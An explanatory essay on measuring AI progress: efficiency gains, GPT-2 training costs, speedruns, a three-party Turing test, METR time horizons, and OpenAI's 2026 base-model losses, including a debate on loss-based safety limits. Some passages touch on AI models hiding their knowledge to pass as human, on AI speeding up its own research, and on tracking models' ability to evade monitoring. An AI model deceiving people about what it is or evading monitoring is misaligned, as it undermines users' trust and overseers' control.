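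If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, its arrival need not have caused a jump in the scores, because networks trained on the small, standard benchmark datasets used little computation. Epoch AI lists about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations for one large LSTM from 2015 and 3 × 10¹⁷ for a leading one from 2017, thousands of times less than GPT-2 used. The transformer's advantage would have been smaller at that scale and grown only as laboratories used more computation.

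The smooth scores are therefore poor evidence that the transformer mattered little. Without it, the 163-fold increase in computation between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have produced a smaller improvement. Ho and colleagues' main formula uses the same exponents for every design, so much of this extra improvement is counted as an effect of scale. They acknowledged that their figure could therefore understate the transformer's contribution. They also tried versions in which the exponents changed, and these fitted almost as well, so the published scores alone can't show which version is right.

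Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods improve unevenly, with long periods of small gains between rare changes of design. They also show that the measured rate of improvement depends on which older model is used for comparison. Recent transformers that use only part of the network for each token have an advantage over an LSTM that grows by about 63% a year, simply because training budgets grow. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore come from growing budgets, and would stop if budgets stopped growing.

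### Efficiency measured by test scores

Loss misses improvements in post-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of ability. They then assumed

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here b measures the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family differ in computation but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

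e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Two of the Llama families gave factors of 4 and 5, and the third gave 20. The researchers were suspicious of the 20 but had no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate of 6 is well above the 2024 study's 2.7, and post-training may explain part of the difference. The range is wide enough, though, that the two estimates don't conflict.

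### What it costs to match GPT-2

A more direct approach is to fix the target and measure how the cost of reaching it changes. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's processors for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. The model scores 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's small open program for training a chatbot, ranks entries by how long eight H100 graphics processors take to beat this score.

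Willison reported in *nanochat* that training a model to match GPT-2 took about 12 hours when nanochat first came out. By late January 2026, Karpathy had cut this to 3.04 hours and about $73. That was nearly 600 times cheaper than in 2019, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In March, changing only the training text cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours and about $48, and *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026) still listed that time in June.

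Much of the saving came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach divided up the fall in cost between 2019, when training GPT-2 cost up to $50,000, and 2024, when Karpathy reproduced it for $672:

| Source of the saving | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10 |
| Better text and fewer repeated passes through it | 3 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the hardware | a little over 2 |

The prices and the number of passes could each be off fourfold, so the last factor could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large. Gundlach doubts that better text accounts for most of the second factor. OpenAI could have saved much of that computation in 2019 by collecting more pages like those it had and training on them fewer times.

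In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use fixed hardware (eight H100s) and fixed web text to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 nats per token as fast as they can. The starting point, Karpathy's 2024 program, took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

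Contestants made most of that progress early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at 3 minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold improvement in about eight months. Over the next 14 months, contestants improved it only by a further factor of 2.1. METR found that nearly all of the first 20 records used or adapted existing techniques, so the contestants were mainly catching up. A third of the later records introduced something new.

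Gundlach therefore averages the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about a 1.6-fold gain per year, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better text. The table compares these figures with the other estimates.

| Source | What became cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | computation for a given loss | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | computation for a given loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 |
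| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | computation for a given ability | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach, 2026 | computation to match the smallest GPT-2, with the same text | 1.6 |
| Willison, quoting Karpathy, 2026 | dollars to match the full GPT-2, including cheaper hardware | 2.5 |

AI systems have begun to set speedrun records too. METR counted four by March 2026, each shared with a person, and rated the ideas behind all four as fairly modest. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs, their best result was 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. This 2% improvement took about 14,000 hours of processor time, so even finding better methods can require a lot of computation.

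Results from small contests may not carry over to the largest models. The speedrun's record shows the ideas that worked but not the effort that went into failures, and some of its tricks work only at one model size. Gains were similar but slightly smaller in a version with a model nearly three times as large. Training text that happens to resemble CORE's questions can also raise a model's score without making the model better in general.

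Small experiments can also miss the most valuable changes. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues tested, replacing an LSTM with a transformer and adding every later improvement they studied reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. A comparison at that scale would have given little sign of the 352-fold advantage they expect from the transformer alone at 2023 scale.

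## Prediction loss and capability, 2022 to 2026

By 2020 readers could do little better than guess whether GPT-3 or a person had written a short news article, so even a much better model could hardly have scored higher. Researchers needed other ways to compare models, and two became prominent after 2022: the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the loss of its base model (the model after pretraining but before any further training). The two often moved separately. From 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely fell. In 2026 their loss fell steeply, but the general measures of capability showed no comparable change in trend.

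### Fluency and the Turing test

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a later version of GPT-3. In 2019 most people had read only the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI picked. With ChatGPT, anyone could ask for a text on any subject and judge it. But nearly every reply was grammatical and on topic, so readers could no longer learn much about the model from the quality of its prose.

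Conversation is a harder test than a news story because the reader can ask questions. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from an online pool. Each interrogator held both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which partner was human. If interrogators guessed at random, the machine would be judged human half the time.

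The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, each with two sets of instructions. In the plain version, the model had to convince the interrogator that it was human and was given some background, such as recent news. In the persona version, it also had to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the plain instructions. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human.

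| System | Instructions | Students | Online pool | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Over 1,023 games, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human more often than they chose the real people. Jones and Bergen describe this as the first evidence of any system passing the three-party test. They had already found that GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time in an easier version, where the interrogator talks to only one partner.

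The pass rates are a poor guide to what the models could do, though. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only half as often, although it was the same network with the same loss. GPT-2's prose had similarly depended on the sampling rule. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the partner's style as the reason for their verdict. They tended to be right when they judged a partner to be human for not knowing something, so a very knowledgeable model has to appear less knowledgeable than it is to win.

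The researchers had also picked the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result shows what a well-chosen prompt can achieve rather than how a typical chatbot would do. A typical game was only eight messages long.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, the evaluation organisation that counted the speedrun records, wanted a measure that would work for models as different as GPT-2 and those of 2025. Most benchmarks can't do this because weak models score almost nothing and strong ones soon score close to the maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) instead rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

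METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. These times come from over 800 attempts by people, most of them professionals with about five years' experience, who worked for 2,529 hours in all. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time.

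They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, so the probability is 50%.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon for 80% success was generally four to six times shorter. If o3's was 22 minutes, then β is 0.86, and the curve gives a success rate of 93% on five-minute tasks and 22% on eight-hour ones. A model with a 110-minute horizon can therefore fail at some tasks that take a person less than two hours and succeed at some that take longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them.

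GPT-2 could write several paragraphs about unicorns, but its horizon on METR's tasks was 2 seconds, meaning that it had an even chance of success only on tasks that take a professional about that long. A horizon of 110 minutes is 3,300 times as long. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and o3 was above that trend.

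Some of the improvement came from handling mistakes better. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in two. o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4, but the tasks it failed were harder. Someone reading a page of either model's prose would be unlikely to notice this difference in handling mistakes.

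Time horizons then grew faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's revised figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold before. The episode notes for AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, list a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

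Later models have been hard to place on the scale. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend into the future, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons over 16 hours. METR presumably excludes them because too few tasks are long enough to test them properly. The longest task in the 2025 collection took people about 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

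Even below 16 hours, the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28 to 47%. A possible bias from METR giving the harder tasks to its better professionals remains untested. It would make those tasks appear shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

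Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed-up could come from models progressing through this easier range. That wouldn't explain fast growth beyond half an hour, where difficulty again rises with time as usual.

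A task's length also depends on who does it. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, which provided little feedback or required searching for information. But their scores on these tasks rose about as fast as on tidier ones, so the trend seems more reliable than a claim that a model can replace an employee for a given number of hours.

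### OpenAI's record of its own losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained the decision in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large corpus. If so, the best single thing to track is how well the network predicts. Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a common measure and to base shared safety standards on it, and thought these goals justified letting competitors see where OpenAI stood.

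*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the team behind that model, quotes the team calling OpenAI's internal codebase its best held-out test text, because the code had never been on the public web. The team joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all of the company's code.

OpenAI labels its chart "log-perplexity", which is another name for loss, but the size of the numbers depends on the base of the logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the chart's figures as average negative natural logarithms, so they are in nats. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values:

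| Model | Loss, nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range for the next forecast abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

If the losses were in bits, the first three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69. These values are far below the perplexities of 20 to 100 in earlier sections, mainly because code is repetitive and the values are per token of OpenAI's vocabulary instead of per word of newspaper text.

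Because loss is an average over tokens, these small steps make a large difference over a whole passage. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats in effect gives the true next token a probability of 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the difference of 0.23 nats adds up to 23, so the later model gives a typical passage of that length about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

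Pachocki associates 0.76 with the point at which a model began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, lists that model without naming it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and also thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably occur in pretraining itself as soon as 2027.

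### Better models at the same loss

OpenAI's loss hardly fell in the almost three years between GPT-4 and the mathematics results. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (late 2025). On that reading, OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

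The line may look slightly flatter than it should because OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the same code took 5% fewer tokens with the new vocabulary, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, and the gain since GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. But the switch could affect only comparisons between models before and after it, and several later models also have nearly equal losses.

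The clearest examples come from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, replied to Pachocki and included Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The reply compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

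| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the index rose by 22 points. The leading models as a group gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if a point means roughly the same on both indexes, the 22-point rise equals about 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5 predicted code clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

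Part of the explanation is that OpenAI measured the loss of each base model, so the chart does not reflect anything a model learns afterwards. The reasoning models went through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards them for correct answers, for instance to a mathematical problem or a coding task. They learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps and to check them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI adds in its post that this kind of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

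A simple calculation shows how much such training can matter. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result, the model solves 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of such problems. Suppose training then teaches it to notice and fix four out of five mistakes. Each step is now right 99% of the time, and the model solves 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The base model and its loss are the same in both cases. Kwa and colleagues' finding that o1 seldom repeated a failed action fits this account.

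Epoch AI found the same pattern in the timing. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line throughout. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months, including how much computation models used to answer a question, so these data can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

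According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. On this view, pretraining still matters when loss is flat, but models with the same loss can differ in ability. Ranking o3 and GPT-4.5 by loss would even put the less capable model first.

### The fall in loss in 2026

Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Their fit leaves out an internal model shown on OpenAI's chart. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

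AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the old rate. Nine months at 7.1 times that rate amount to more than five years of progress, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. The lead would be two years if the speed-up were fourfold, or seven if it were tenfold. That is larger than GPT-3's lead on the Penn Treebank, but still too small to count as a discontinuity.

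How large the recent speed-up looks depends on which trend one extends. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The models of late 2025 were well behind that average pace, and those of 2026 roughly caught up. Published losses did fall much faster between late 2025 and 2026, but people disagree about the cause.

OpenAI may have postponed gains in pretraining, which then arrived together. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, a year before the break, so the company already knew how to build a better predictor. It then went back to base models with higher losses and focused on reasoning. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 and places GPT-5.5 at about the same level as GPT-4.5, which suggests that the first part of the fall only brought the loss back to what GPT-4.5 had achieved. The loss fell much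 further in the later models, so postponement can't be the whole explanation unless OpenAI had several years of unused improvements.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. This would roughly fit with Anthropic having postponed less and so having less to catch up on. Only the slopes are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

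Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Recent models train more on code, and the test consists entirely of code, so a model could improve sharply on it without predicting other text much better. Similarly, GPT-2 did worse on the One Billion Word Benchmark than models that had trained on matching text. Raschka, who welcomed the chart as evidence that pretraining still helps, says ordinary gains can come partly from the proportion of code in the training text. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

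Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training text. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and loss predicted capability about equally well whichever kind was used. But these were other companies' models, so OpenAI's could still have shifted towards code in 2026. Anthropic's curve doesn't settle the matter, because a similar shift in Anthropic's models would bend it in the same way. OpenAI could answer the question fairly easily by publishing its models' losses on ordinary prose.

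AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research that produces better models. The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, whose index scores METR estimates have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for this estimate and reports METR's judgment that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

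Outsiders can't check that judgment properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, interprets the same scores differently. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because of a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the second may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later at another company.

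This is a reasonable objection to the claim about Anthropic's index, but it cannot explain a falling pretraining loss, which is measured before reinforcement learning begins. Help from AI, more computation, or better training text could affect both the index and the loss. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without such a chart, nobody outside the company can estimate how much each factor contributed, as Ho and colleagues tried to do for earlier models.

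If lower loss makes models more capable, the general measures of capability should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, did. On 5 December three METR researchers published a possible explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason, try something and correct it. Scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length depend on both skills, while base-model loss measures only the first. If the balance between the two has changed at OpenAI, the trends in loss and capability can change slope at different dates.

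METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. It fits well with the years when loss stayed flat but the use of output tokens improved. In 2026, the index's trend held steady while pretraining gains sped up, so the hypothesis implies that progress in using output tokens slowed at about the same time. The indexes might instead have missed a real acceleration. If the best models already pass most of the tests in an index, a better model can't score much higher, and METR has warned that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

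### Loss as a limit and as a forecast

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

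First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without coming noticeably closer to any limit on loss. Second, a company could change its measured loss through its choice of training set-up or test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. Third, a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. According to oaoage, Anthropic would also track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary.

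Ivanov tried to put a number on the first objection. The 19 open models were all reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

after adjusting the losses for differences in vocabulary. The coefficient c is how fast scores rise among models with equal losses. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (35 to 75%) would have happened at a fixed loss. A limit on loss could then at most halve the rate of progress, by Ivanov's estimate.

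Half might be too low for companies working under a limit, because they would move effort from pretraining to whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov acknowledges this and doubts how well results from open models apply to the leading closed ones. OpenAI has improved much faster than Ivanov's yearly rate before. o3 appeared about eleven months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, which is over three times that rate. But that gain came with the introduction of a new method, and Ivanov's sample begins after it. Further gains at fixed loss may be slower unless somebody finds another method as important.

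When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a separate weakness in using loss for forecasting. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Gwern made the same complaint about GPT-3 in 2021, with five fewer years of data. The chart places groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, but nobody could have added that label until the results had appeared.

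Even afterwards, the label may not carry over to other models. Du and colleagues had found that some abilities appear at about the same loss in models of different sizes, but they compared base models with similar training. The mathematics results came from a system with years of improvements in post-training. OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the same base model would have solved any of those problems with the post-training of 2023, or whether a base model at 0.80 would solve some of them with better post-training.

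Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 was at least made in advance. But as overfeed.news reports it, Pachocki predicted only further transformative capabilities, and didn't name a task that a model at 0.70 will be able to do but a model at 0.76 won't. If the loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, compared with about three years at the rate of the years before.
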